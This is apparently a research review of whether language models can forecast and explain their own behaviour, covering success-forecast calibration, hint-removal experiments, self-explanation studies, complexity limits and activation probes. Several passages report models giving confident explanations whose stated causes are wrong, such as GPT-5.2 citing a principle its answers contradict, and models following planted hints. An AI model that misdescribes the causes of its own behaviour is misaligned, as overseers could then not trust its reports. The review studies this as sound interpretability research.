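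Lower confidence did not always make forecasts better at distinguishing success from failure. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Telling reviewers to look for bugs made them less overconfident, but for GPT-5.2 Codex it lowered forecasts almost equally for good and bad solutions. Simply rescaling that model's forecasts calibrated them better than the instruction did.

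Kaddour and colleagues did not test whether a model, before starting a task, forecasts its own success better than another model does. But the three models' early forecasts of whether an agent would succeed agreed on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared forecasts were right. All three models' forecasts were therefore too optimistic, and asking a second model would seldom have exposed this.

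Search agents make similar errors. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through their tasks, the agents gave themselves an average 77% chance of success, but 31% of the attempts succeeded.

Agents can underestimate how fast they work. In *AgentTime* (2026), three newer models forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks, and most of their forecasts were too long: 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for Claude Fable 5.1. General optimism would have made these forecasts too short. In a preliminary study, Claude Fable 5 estimated that a skilled person would need about four times as long as it would itself, so the models were not simply giving human working times.

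Training can make agents' forecasts of success more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small Qwen agent to state, at every step, its chance of eventually succeeding. For a forecast c, the agent received a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average reward is highest when the forecast equals the true chance of success. If the true chance is 30%, forecasting 30% earns 0.79 on average, while forecasting 90% earns only 0.43.

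On recorded attempts in three text-based environments, training raised the AUROC of the forecasts from 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46 to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, because attempts that have already run long are more likely to fail. After Hathidara removed the influence of step number and length, the trained forecasts still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so they also contained some other information.

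Hathidara also trained an agent as it acted in one of the environments, a simulated household, and separated two skills that a single AUROC combines. The agent learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. A forecast based on the agent's own state should add the most in this second comparison, because it removes the effect of the task's difficulty, which an outsider could also learn.

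## Forecasting how a changed prompt would change the answer

Suppose someone gives a model a multiple-choice question that ends with "Hint: The answer is B", and the model answers B. They then ask whether it would still have answered B without the hint, and the model has to reply without trying the question again.

Researchers find the correct forecast by running both prompts. If the model answers B with the hint and A without it, it should have forecast that removing the hint would change its answer to A. If it answers B both times, it should have forecast no change.

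### Predicting the effect of a hint

In 2024, Binder and colleagues found no sign that models have an advantage in making this kind of forecast about themselves. A model trained on its own behaviour was right 74.5% of the time about whether it would give way to the user, and a different model trained on the same behaviour was right 76.5% of the time.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did find an advantage. They added a hint naming a randomly chosen option to MMLU questions, and trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict both whether removing the hint would change each model's answer and what the answer would be without it.

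| Model predicted | Model forecasting | Whole forecast correct | Whether the answer changes (F1) | Answer without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.4% | 87.0 | 90.6% |
| Qwen | Llama | 58.1% | 70.5 | 71.6% |
| Llama | Llama | 63.8% | 74.2 | 75.3% |
| Llama | Qwen | 56.7% | 71.3 | 67.8% |

The F1 score combines the share of cases of one kind that a forecaster identifies with the share of its predictions of that kind that are correct. The score reported here averages the F1 for cases where the answer changes and the F1 for cases where it doesn't, so a forecaster that always gave the same reply would score only about 40.

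Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, by 25.3 points for Qwen and 7.1 for Llama. Without training, Qwen got only 8.9% of the forecasts about itself completely right. It predicted that its answer would change in 8.6% of cases, but the answer changed in two-thirds.

Since the hints were random, about one in four should have named the option Qwen would have chosen anyway. Qwen's answer changed on 929 of the 1,395 test questions, so it must have followed roughly 89% of the hints that disagreed with its own answer. A forecaster can therefore assume that Qwen follows every hint, and predict only the one-letter answer Qwen would give without a hint. This may explain the advantage, since a model could make that prediction about itself by self-simulation.

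Llama received a weaker hint, the answer to "the previous, unrelated question", and followed only about half of the hints that disagreed with its own answer. A forecaster therefore also has to judge whether the hint would sway Llama. Llama was 7.5 points better than Qwen at predicting what it would answer without the hint, but only 2.9 points better at predicting whether its answer would change. So a model may predict its own answers better than another model can, but have little advantage in predicting what influences them.

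Li and colleagues also found that models had an advantage when predicting the effect of altering their own activations or describing what their own internal features respond to. But Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did (77.0 against 76.2 out of 100), while Qwen scored 70.3.

### Behaviours found in real conversations

Results with planted hints may not carry over to other influences on a model's answer. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to acknowledge a hint in their written reasoning when it had influenced their answer. According to *Would this change your answer?*, this method gained 35 percentage points with hints, but only 2 points on a more general set of benchmark questions.

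*Would this change your answer?* looks for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads 30 responses to the same prompt, picks out something odd, and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the wrong range for the function's output. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently treated the parameters as the upper and lower limits because of their original names.

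Each experiment of this kind gives a claim with a known truth value, such as "renaming the parameters would change the stated range". The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. The false claims are plausible, because the investigator thought each edit worth testing. The researchers then trained two Qwen models on about 37,000 and 40,000 claims. In each example, the model saw its own conversation and a claim about it, and had to answer yes or no.

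The training carried over to planted hints, which the training data had not targeted. The table gives accuracies, calculated from the published error rates, on a test where guessing scores 50%. The last column gives the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations but had no such training.

| Model predicted | Kind of hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
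| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion in a moral dispute | 50.0% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cue in an MMLU question | 50.0% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion in a moral dispute | 50.0% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Cue in an MMLU question | 59.0% | 72.0% | 79.5% |

Claude, which had not been trained on Qwen's behavior, did better than the trained models in three of the four comparisons. On MMLU, Claude could do well with little information about Qwen. If the cue points to the right answer, Qwen would probably have given that answer without the cue, and Claude can usually identify the right answer. On claims from real conversations, the trained models' AUROCs were at most 0.03 above or below Claude's.

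To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 claims about one of them, then on an equal number about the other. Self-prediction and cross-prediction were still tied on about 1,500 new claims about Qwen and 1,400 about Llama.

Access to the target's activations didn't help another model predict it either. Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUROC of 0.814 when it predicted Gemma from the conversation alone, and between 0.808 and 0.812 when it also had three tools that turn activations into descriptions in words. One of the tools often described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. The causal information may still exist in the network, since these tools could be missing it.

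### Training on a former self

Training a model to forecast its behaviour can change that behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar found with behaviour rates. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used a penalty to limit this drift. They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with and without a hint, and turned each pair of answers into a correct explanation, such as "the response would change to A". They then trained the model to minimise the average of

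loss = −log p(e | q) + λ · KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

In the first term, q is the question about removing the hint, e is the correct explanation of the original model's behaviour, and p(e | q) is the probability that the model being trained gives that explanation. The second term, the penalty, compares the original model's probabilities for each answer y to an ordinary prompt x, written p₀, with the current ones, written p. The KL divergence is the sum of p₀ log(p₀/p) over the possible answers, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The strength of the penalty is set by λ, which was 1 in the main experiments.

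Suppose the original model answers B 80% of the time and A 20%, while the model in training answers B 60% and A 40%. The divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4) = 0.09. If the model in training gives the correct explanation a probability of 0.5, the first term of the loss is 0.69 and the total is 0.78.

The penalty reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it, so the trained model still behaved differently from the original on some questions. Suppose the hint changes the original model's answer from A to B, but the trained model answers A either way. An accurate explanation of the original model would then be wrong about the trained model. On new questions where the two differed in this way, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time, although all its training labels described the original model.

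Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in two other tasks. In one, the model judged whether people who described a quarrel on Reddit were in the wrong, and the researchers changed the instruction that framed the story. The explanations matched the model's present behaviour in 82% of disagreements. In the other, the model had to explain how describing the user as, for example, a sex-education teacher affected whether it refused a request. The explanations matched in only 63% of disagreements, perhaps because a refusal is a property of a whole reply rather than a single letter.

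Without the penalty, the explanations instead fitted the original model better than the trained one. The unpenalised model's behaviour had also drifted much further from the original's. During training on hints, both of its answers matched the original model's on about 54% of questions, compared with 86% for the penalised model.

One possible explanation for the reversal is that the model can learn the labels in two ways. It can work out its own answers, which succeeds when the labels usually match its current behaviour, or it can learn a separate account of how the original model behaved, which works better when the labels often conflict with its current behaviour. Guo and colleagues tested a similar idea by rewriting the labels at every training step so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour. When at least 70% agreed, the explanations followed the model's own behaviour.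 At 60% or below, they became inaccurate about both the current and the original model.

Other results don't fit a simple threshold. The researchers also trained Qwen on labels that described Llama, while the penalty kept Qwen's behaviour close to the original. Llama's labels agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. A higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, increased the drift but also strengthened the preference for present behaviour. With small adapters, the model's behaviour drifted but this preference did not appear. The researchers acknowledge that their account of when the effect appears is incomplete.

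### Ruling out easier explanations

The trained model's behaviour might simply have become easier to explain. To check this, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the first model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the first model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the first model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time.

This comparison comes close to the test with nearly identical models that the 2024 experiments lacked. The copy started from the same weights and had thousands of examples of the first model's behaviour, but it still did almost ten points worse. Its explanations also fitted its own behaviour better than the behaviour it had trained on. We would expect these results if each model works out its own answers, because the copy should go wrong mainly where it would answer differently from the first model. The first model's advantage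 would then disappear over a copy that always gave the same answers.

A test with nonsense questions gives even better evidence of self-simulation. One question asks for the microphase label of a "sorvian crystal specimen" and offers four invented words as options. The researchers trained Qwen to choose particular answers to these questions, but never trained it to explain those choices. It still correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5% of these questions, and for 79.8% of nonsense questions it had never seen.

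On the unseen questions, the model followed the hints, and its answers without hints were spread almost evenly over the four options. There was no right answer to guess and no record of past choices to recall, so the model had to work out somehow which answer it would give without the hint. A Qwen model that had not trained on nonsense questions did no better than chance at explaining this model's behaviour. The experiment lacked a comparison with a second copy trained on the same nonsense answers, which might have developed similar habits on new questions.

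### Do the answer and the explanation share a computation?

If a model explains its behaviour by working out its answer, an intervention that changes the answer should also change the explanation. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another and measure how the output changes.

They used pairs of questions with the same hint. Removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not to the other. The researchers copied the activations at one layer and one token from the first question to the second, or in the opposite direction. They did this once while the model was answering the questions, and once while it was explaining how removing the hint would affect its answers. For each patch, they calculated

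effect = (patched score − original score) / (source score − original score)

where each score shows how strongly the network favours one output over another. If the score is −2 in the original run, 4 in the run that supplies the activations, and 1 after the patch, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. The patch has moved the output halfway.

Across layers and tokens, the patches' effects on answers and on explanations had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.527 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original model. So patches that changed the penalised model's answers also tended to change its explanations.

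Some correlation is expected because both runs contain the same question, and a patch to that text can affect everything computed from it. The much lower figure for the unpenalised model is therefore more informative than the 0.89 alone, since that model also gave many correct explanations of the original model.

Another weakness of the patching test matters more for counterfactual forecasts. The 0.89 concerns only the answer with the hint, but a forecast also depends on the answer without it. When the researchers repeated the test for the answer without the hint, the effects were at most about half as large. They correlated with effects on explanations in one direction of copying but not the other, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. This test was also noisier because the two prompts no longer shared the patched text. The evidence for a shared computation is therefore good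 for the answer the model gives with the hint, but much weaker for the answer it would have given without it.

### Explanations in a model's own words

In the forecasts discussed so far, someone else chose the change. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, had models propose their own edit to the input that would change their answer. Suppose a model rejects a loan application from someone who earns $30,000 a year. It could propose raising the income to $5 million. That would probably lead to approval, but it is of little use to the applicant, who would benefit more from knowing whether $35,000 would be enough.

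By default, the models proposed edits that changed their answer but were larger than necessary. Smaller edits were more informative but often failed to change the answer. The models also didn't try to predict their own response to an edit before proposing it, and prompting them to do so in their written reasoning didn't significantly improve the results. Proposing an edit is harder than judging a given one because the model has to search through many possible edits and forecast its answer to each.

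Another paper with the same first author, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reports that models' explanations do help others predict them. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer model then has to predict how the first model will answer a similar question, in which up to two details about the patient are different. The observer makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The measure, called normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes, after subtracting any new errors it causes:

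gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. The gain is the increase in accuracy divided by the original error rate, which is 0.0955 / 0.275, or 35%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations lowered accuracy. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

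To look for self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other families' explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
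| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

The advantage appears in every family, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. But explanations from other families provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so another capable model could have written most of what makes these explanations useful. Observers without an explanation were wrong on a little over a quarter of the questions, so a 3-point difference in the gain is less than one percentage point of accuracy.

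The explanations help partly by correcting a bias in the observers. Without explanations, observers too often expected a small change in the question to change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. Almost any sensible explanation might reduce this bias, because it draws attention to the details that haven't changed.

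Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so an observer who believed its explanation would have made the wrong prediction.

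*Would this change your answer?* reports less encouraging results for explanations of odd behaviour in real conversations. Untrained models' explanations didn't help observers predict the effect of edits. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the models confidently described causes that were often wrong. Questions about patients or employees list the relevant details in a fixed format, so a model can name the two or three that matter, but in a long conversation the cause may be something as easy to overlook as a parameter's name.

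### Why the results differ

Both Li and colleagues and *Would this change your answer?* used the same pair of models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of comparison model can't explain their conflicting results on trained forecasts. But Qwen and Llama belong to different families, so resemblance could still explain the advantage that Li and colleagues found.

The difference between planted hints and natural causes is a better candidate explanation. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that a model has to learn the target's general habits before any private information can help it, and that this takes more examples when the behaviours are varied. Another possible explanation is that the model predicts by self-simulation, which is much better suited to predicting a one-letter answer than the rate at which a model misdescribes a program over 30 long responses. If so, more training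 examples would not produce an advantage on most of the natural behaviours.

Binder and colleagues found no advantage in predicting whether a model would give way to a planted hint, though, so a hint alone isn't enough to produce one. What the forecaster is asked to predict may matter more. Li and colleagues required it to name the answer without the hint, and most of Llama's advantage came from that part of the forecast. The two null results come from yes-or-no questions. If a model's advantage comes from knowing its own answers, it should help with a yes-or-no question only when the reply depends on those answers. The reply did depend on them for Qwen, which followed nearly every hint, but it need not for a model that sometimes resists.

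Drift could hide self-knowledge, because a model that correctly describes its present behaviour can be marked wrong if researchers score it against its past behaviour. An outside forecaster doesn't have this problem. Li and colleagues scored their models against past behaviour and still found an advantage. But they used no penalty for drift, and Guo and colleagues found that models trained without one explain the original model better than they explain themselves. The advantage may therefore come from the original weights being a good starting point for learning about the original model, rather than from the trained model consulting its current behaviour. Drift also doesn't seem to explain the tie in *Would this change your answer?*, since with a similar penalty Qwen's behaviour hardly changed but its forecasts were no better.

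To forecast its answer, a model must apply its own tendencies to a new prompt, whereas to explain its answer, it can mention the details it relies on and leave the observer to apply them. A model could therefore explain itself slightly better than others can without being better at forecasting itself. But the explanation study could also detect much smaller effects than the forecasting test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found an advantage of about one percentage point for explanations, and the forecasting test could easily have missed an advantage of that size with roughly 1,500 claims about Qwen and 1,400 about Llama.

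## How much of an answer is settled before it is written

A model can reliably predict a property of a 500-word answer in one forward pass only if that property can be computed in far fewer steps than it takes to write the answer. Complexity theory sets some limits on when this is possible. Researchers have also tested which features of an answer they can read from a network's internal state before it writes the first word.

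### When there is no shortcut

Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a century without working out its position on every day in between. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram argues that some systems allow no such shortcut, even for someone who knows their rules completely. He calls these systems computationally irreducible. Predicting one takes almost as many computational steps as the system itself goes through.

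His examples are cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from the colours around it. Some rules soon produce a repeating pattern, so the thousandth row is easy to predict. With others, the only apparent way to find the thousandth row is to compute the 999 before it.

But a system can be unpredictable in detail and still have predictable features. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, took the 256 simplest automata and looked for coarser versions of them. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, threw away some of the information in each block, and checked whether another automaton could predict what was left. If f is the original rule, g the coarse rule, C the step that discards detail and a the starting row, they needed

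C(f applied T·t times to a) = g applied t times to C(a)

where T is the number of original steps in one coarse step. In other words, running the full system and then discarding detail must give the same result as discarding the detail first and running the coarse system.

They found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for instance, produces a pattern that looks random, but a solid run of black cells loses one cell at each end with every step. Anyone can therefore predict that a run of 101 cells will be 41 cells long after 30 steps, without computing the rows in between.

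Not every shortcut is useful, though. To Israeli and Goldenfeld's knowledge, rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that anyone had proved irreducible. The predictable feature they found for it is that the sequence 01010 never appears after the first row, but we learn almost nothing about the pattern from this. They could also search for any feature that had a shortcut, whereas someone who wants to know whether a film review will be favourable has already chosen the feature. So an answer's length or tone may have a shortcut even if its exact wording has none, and researchers have to check each property separately.

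### What one forward pass can compute

Complexity theory has a more precise version of Wolfram's idea, which is not itself a theorem about language models. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a kind of circuit can reproduce anything a transformer computes in one forward pass. The circuit consists of threshold gates, each of which checks whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are 1. A longer prompt requires more gates, but the circuit's depth (the longest chain of gates between input and output) doesn't grow, because the transformer has the same number of layers whatever the length of the prompt. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰.

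When a model writes text before its answer, it lengthens the chain of computation that leads to the answer. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this helps for a prompt of n tokens.

| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory (the class L) |
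| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and possibly more |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in such a number of steps (the class P) |

The first and last rows together limit what a one-pass forecast can do:

1. Take any yes-or-no problem in P. Some transformer can solve it by writing out its working and ending with "yes" or "no".
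2. Suppose that for every such transformer there were a forecaster, also a transformer, that could read the same prompt and predict the final word in one pass without ever being wrong.
3. The forecaster would then be solving the original problem in one pass, so the problem would be in TC⁰.
4. Since this would be true of every problem in P, the classes P and TC⁰ would be the same.

Most complexity theorists believe that P is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, there are transformers whose final word no transformer can always predict in one pass. This limit is the same whether a model is predicting its own output or another model's, so it can't explain why a model would be better at one than the other.

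Suppose a prompt lists a thousand swaps among five cups and asks where the ball ends up. A model can write down the ball's position after each swap, which takes a thousand easy steps. A forecaster has to work out the final position directly from the list. No transformer can do this in one pass for lists of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class most theorists believe is larger.

Letting the forecaster write a few words first would not change much. For a 1,000-token prompt, log n is about ten, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete reasoning problem that so few steps would help with.

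The results also rest on assumptions about the network. The limit on a single pass assumes that the network's internal numbers have at most about log n bits of precision. To show that written steps can reach all of P, Merrill and Sabharwal used an idealised transformer that spreads its attention equally over the tokens it selects and normalises its activations in a slightly unusual way. A model trained on ordinary text may make much worse use of its written steps. The limit on a single pass has held up better as theorists have varied the assumptions. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without chain of thought tend to place them inside TC⁰.

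### What the argument leaves open

The argument applies to forecasts that must be right for every prompt, however long. A network could still follow the ball through twenty swaps, and a forecaster could still be right most of the time if most of the prompts people send are easy. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their negative results mainly concern exact solutions, although some extend to approximate ones.

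How much is settled in advance also depends on the property being predicted. The final position of the ball is hard to predict, but the length, language and opening words of the same answer are easy. If the model writes one line for each swap, for example, a forecaster can estimate the length from a rough count of the swaps.

The fixed depth of a forward pass doesn't explain why models failed in 2024 to predict a main character's name, a paragraph's length or a film review's verdict, because none of these is obviously the last step of a long calculation. A detective usually appears near the start of a story, and a reviewer can decide to praise a film before writing the review. Either the network had not settled these properties before it had to answer, or it had settled them but could not report them.

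### Reading the length of an answer in advance

To find out what the network has settled, researchers can train a probe on its activations at the last token of the prompt, before it writes anything. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, did this with four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and the base versions of the same models. Their probes predicted six properties of the coming answer:

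- its length and the number of reasoning steps in it
- which animal the model would introduce into a story, and which option it would choose after a short explanation
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be right, and whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

In the chat models, the probes' predictions of length and reasoning steps correlated strongly with the real values. The other probes clearly beat chance, which was 25% for the animal, 20% for the multiple-choice option and 50% for the last two properties. They also beat chance on new datasets of the same kind. Within a model family, larger models gave better results on the properties tested.

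Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, focused on length and used stricter comparisons. Their probe was a single linear layer, so it could do little computation of its own. They compared its average error with the average error from always guessing the median length. These are the errors for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens.

| Type of prompt | Guessing the median | Probe |
|---|---|---|
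| Counting down from a given number | 150.2 | 5.3 |
| School maths | 58.7 | 42.3 |
| Competition maths | 166.3 | 115.3 |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 204.2 | 117.2 |
| Problems with long reasoning | 212.2 | 141.7 |
| Trivia | 57.9 | 44.2 |

The countdown prompts are a check on the method, because the prompt determines the answer's length. For the other types of prompt, the probes' errors were between 57% and 88% of the error from always guessing the median length, across three models. The researchers left out answers that had not finished after 1,024 tokens, which removed about a third of the answers to the problems with long reasoning.

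On school maths, the researchers also measured how much of this information they could get from the wording of the question. A simple regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary had an error of 50.5 tokens, about halfway between the error from always guessing the median length and the probe's error. Some error is unavoidable because the model doesn't always write the same answer. When they sampled ten answers to each question, an answer's length typically differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens. Using that figure as an estimate of the lowest possible error, they found that the probe achieved 69% of the possible improvement over always guessing the median, and the regression achieved 34%.

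The network doesn't completely fix an answer's length at the start. In 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, a probe that read the activations throughout the answer predicted the remaining length more accurately than a countdown from the first estimate, by more than one token. In Qwen3-4B's answers to school maths problems, the estimated number of tokens remaining rose by an average of 73 when the model wrote "Wait", which often precedes a correction, but fell by about 1 at comparable positions without it. However, the probe may just have learned to respond to that word.

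Merzouk and colleagues also added the probe's direction to Llama's activations at one layer. Depending on the strength and sign, the average answer shrank from 227 tokens to 155 or grew to 283. This shows that the direction can influence length, but not that the network uses it without this intervention. They did not test whether adding a random direction would have a similar effect. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) likewise concludes that hidden states contain enough information to predict length.

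### Reading whether an answer will be right

Activations also contain information about future mistakes. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt predicted whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass its tests. Over 444 tasks, the probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a predictor that used only prompt length.

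In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used trivia questions to train probes to predict whether models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer correctly. The probes also predicted success on other kinds of factual question, and did so better than the models' stated confidence.

The baseline comparisons are weak evidence that this information is private to the model. Prompt length is a poor measure of how hard a programming task is, and a different language model could judge the difficulty much better by reading the task. When Ashuach and colleagues compared probes on different models' activations, they found no reliable advantage across all questions for probes on a model's own activations. The code probe may likewise be detecting mostly general difficulty.

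### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A rhyme is a better test of planning because it concerns one particular word. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), cited by Merzouk and colleagues, traced the internal computations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it chose a rhyme word before writing the line containing it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) adds that Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

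Later work on open models suggests that this ability depends on model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) removed the second lines of 1,200 rhyming couplets, had models write new ones, and trained probes to predict the coming words. In ordinary text, such probes get steadily less accurate for words further ahead. In couplets, information about the coming words was concentrated at the last word of the first line and at the line break. The signal at the line break emerged only as models got larger.

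The probe result alone doesn't show that the network planned the rhyme. If the first line ends in "night", a probe can use that word to predict that the next line will end in "light", even if the network hasn't computed a rhyme yet. Changing the activations and checking whether the rhyme changes is a better test.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line of a couplet and steered the model towards a different one. In Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the second line then tended to end with the new rhyme.

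If a model plans a rhyme, the plan should also affect the words before it. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a way to measure this with lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Researchers delete the couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then have the model complete what remains. If the earlier words were chosen to fit "trick", the model should choose it more often than it does after other lines.

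In the Qwen3 models, steering changed the words in the middle of the line, but the changed words did little to set up the new rhyme. When the researchers kept those words and stopped steering, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The early choice of rhyme apparently had much more effect on the last word than on the words leading up to it.

Smaller models may not choose a rhyme word in advance. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, interventions at the line break left the rhyme unchanged across 8,640 lines, but the same interventions changed it when the researchers applied them as the model wrote the rhyme word. The researchers suggest that planning begins somewhere between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, although a plan could exist in a form that their method doesn't detect.

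The larger models are the interesting case for self-prediction. If the network has chosen the last word of a line at the line break, it doesn't need to work out the eight or ten words in between to predict that word.

### What the prompt gives away

Researchers can easily mistake information about the prompt for information about the model, because activations contain both. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network. Singh and colleagues show how much this can matter when models report on their own hidden states.

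Singh and colleagues re-examined the sentence-labelling test. In one version, the labels depend on the direction in which the model's activations vary most. They trained classifiers only on input embeddings, the vectors the network looks up for each token before its first layer. These classifiers were at least as accurate as the model's own labels.

They repeated this with a test about conflicting beliefs. Researchers give a model that can correctly name Paris as the capital of France a text claiming that the capital is Rome. They measure how strongly each belief appears across the layers, sort the results into three levels, and ask the model to report the level. The classifiers received only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", which didn't show that the prompt contained a conflict. The table gives the accuracy for each belief.

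| Who predicts the level | Llama 3 70B, known fact | Llama 3 70B, false claim | Gemma 3 27B, known fact | Gemma 3 27B, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier given subject and false answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier given true and false answers | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers pick up something simple, such as how common a name is. A model may hold on to a fact about a country more firmly if many texts mention that country. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the classifiers had up to 450 training examples and the models saw 30, but it shows that a model could perform this well without using its hidden states. It doesn't show that the models did so, or that no version of the test could require privileged access.

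Probes of future output need the same control. One example is the regression on the wording of maths questions, which accounted for about half of the length probe's improvement over the median. The other half could still come from features of the question that a simple regression doesn't capture but another language model would detect.

A stronger control would be to train one probe on the model's activations and another on a different model's, with the same prompts and the same answers to predict.

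### From what a probe can read to what a model can report

To report information that a probe can read, the network has to carry that information to the point where it chooses the next token and turn it into the right word. The network may never have learned to do this in ordinary training.

Dong and colleagues compared models' own estimates of their answer length with predictions from probes. They asked each model to estimate how many tokens its answer would have and then write it, and they checked the estimate against an answer the model had written in a separate run. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, even with worked examples in the prompt. Most of the chat models did only slightly better, and all of them did far worse than the probes.

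The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on the lengths of many answers, while the models had at most a few examples. Unfamiliarity with token counts can't fully explain the models' poor results, however, because a rank correlation only requires a model to give higher estimates for longer answers. Stated estimates can still be useful. Merzouk and colleagues mention that in 2023 Zheng and colleagues used models' own estimates of their response length to group requests for faster processing.

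Aoki and colleagues found a similar gap in their fixed-sentence experiment, which tested whether models could change their activations instead of reporting them. The models received a score after each of 50 turns. The score rose as a probe read the activations as more positive in one condition, rose as it read them as more negative in another, and was random in a third. For the middle layer and sentences of neutral sentiment, the probe's reading drifted upward in all three conditions, so the drift was not a response to the score. Across four models and three datasets, the score had some significant effects, but they were small and inconsistent. Even with feedback, a model may be unable to use a quantity that a probe can read easily.

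### Evidence from forecasts of a reasoned choice

Naphade and colleagues tried to explain how a model forecasts an answer it would reach only after reasoning. Their benchmark includes 196 ethical dilemmas, selected from 750 because three other models disagreed strongly about them. A model first reasons about each dilemma in writing and gives probabilities for the two options. In separate runs, it forecasts those probabilities without reasoning and answers the dilemma immediately.

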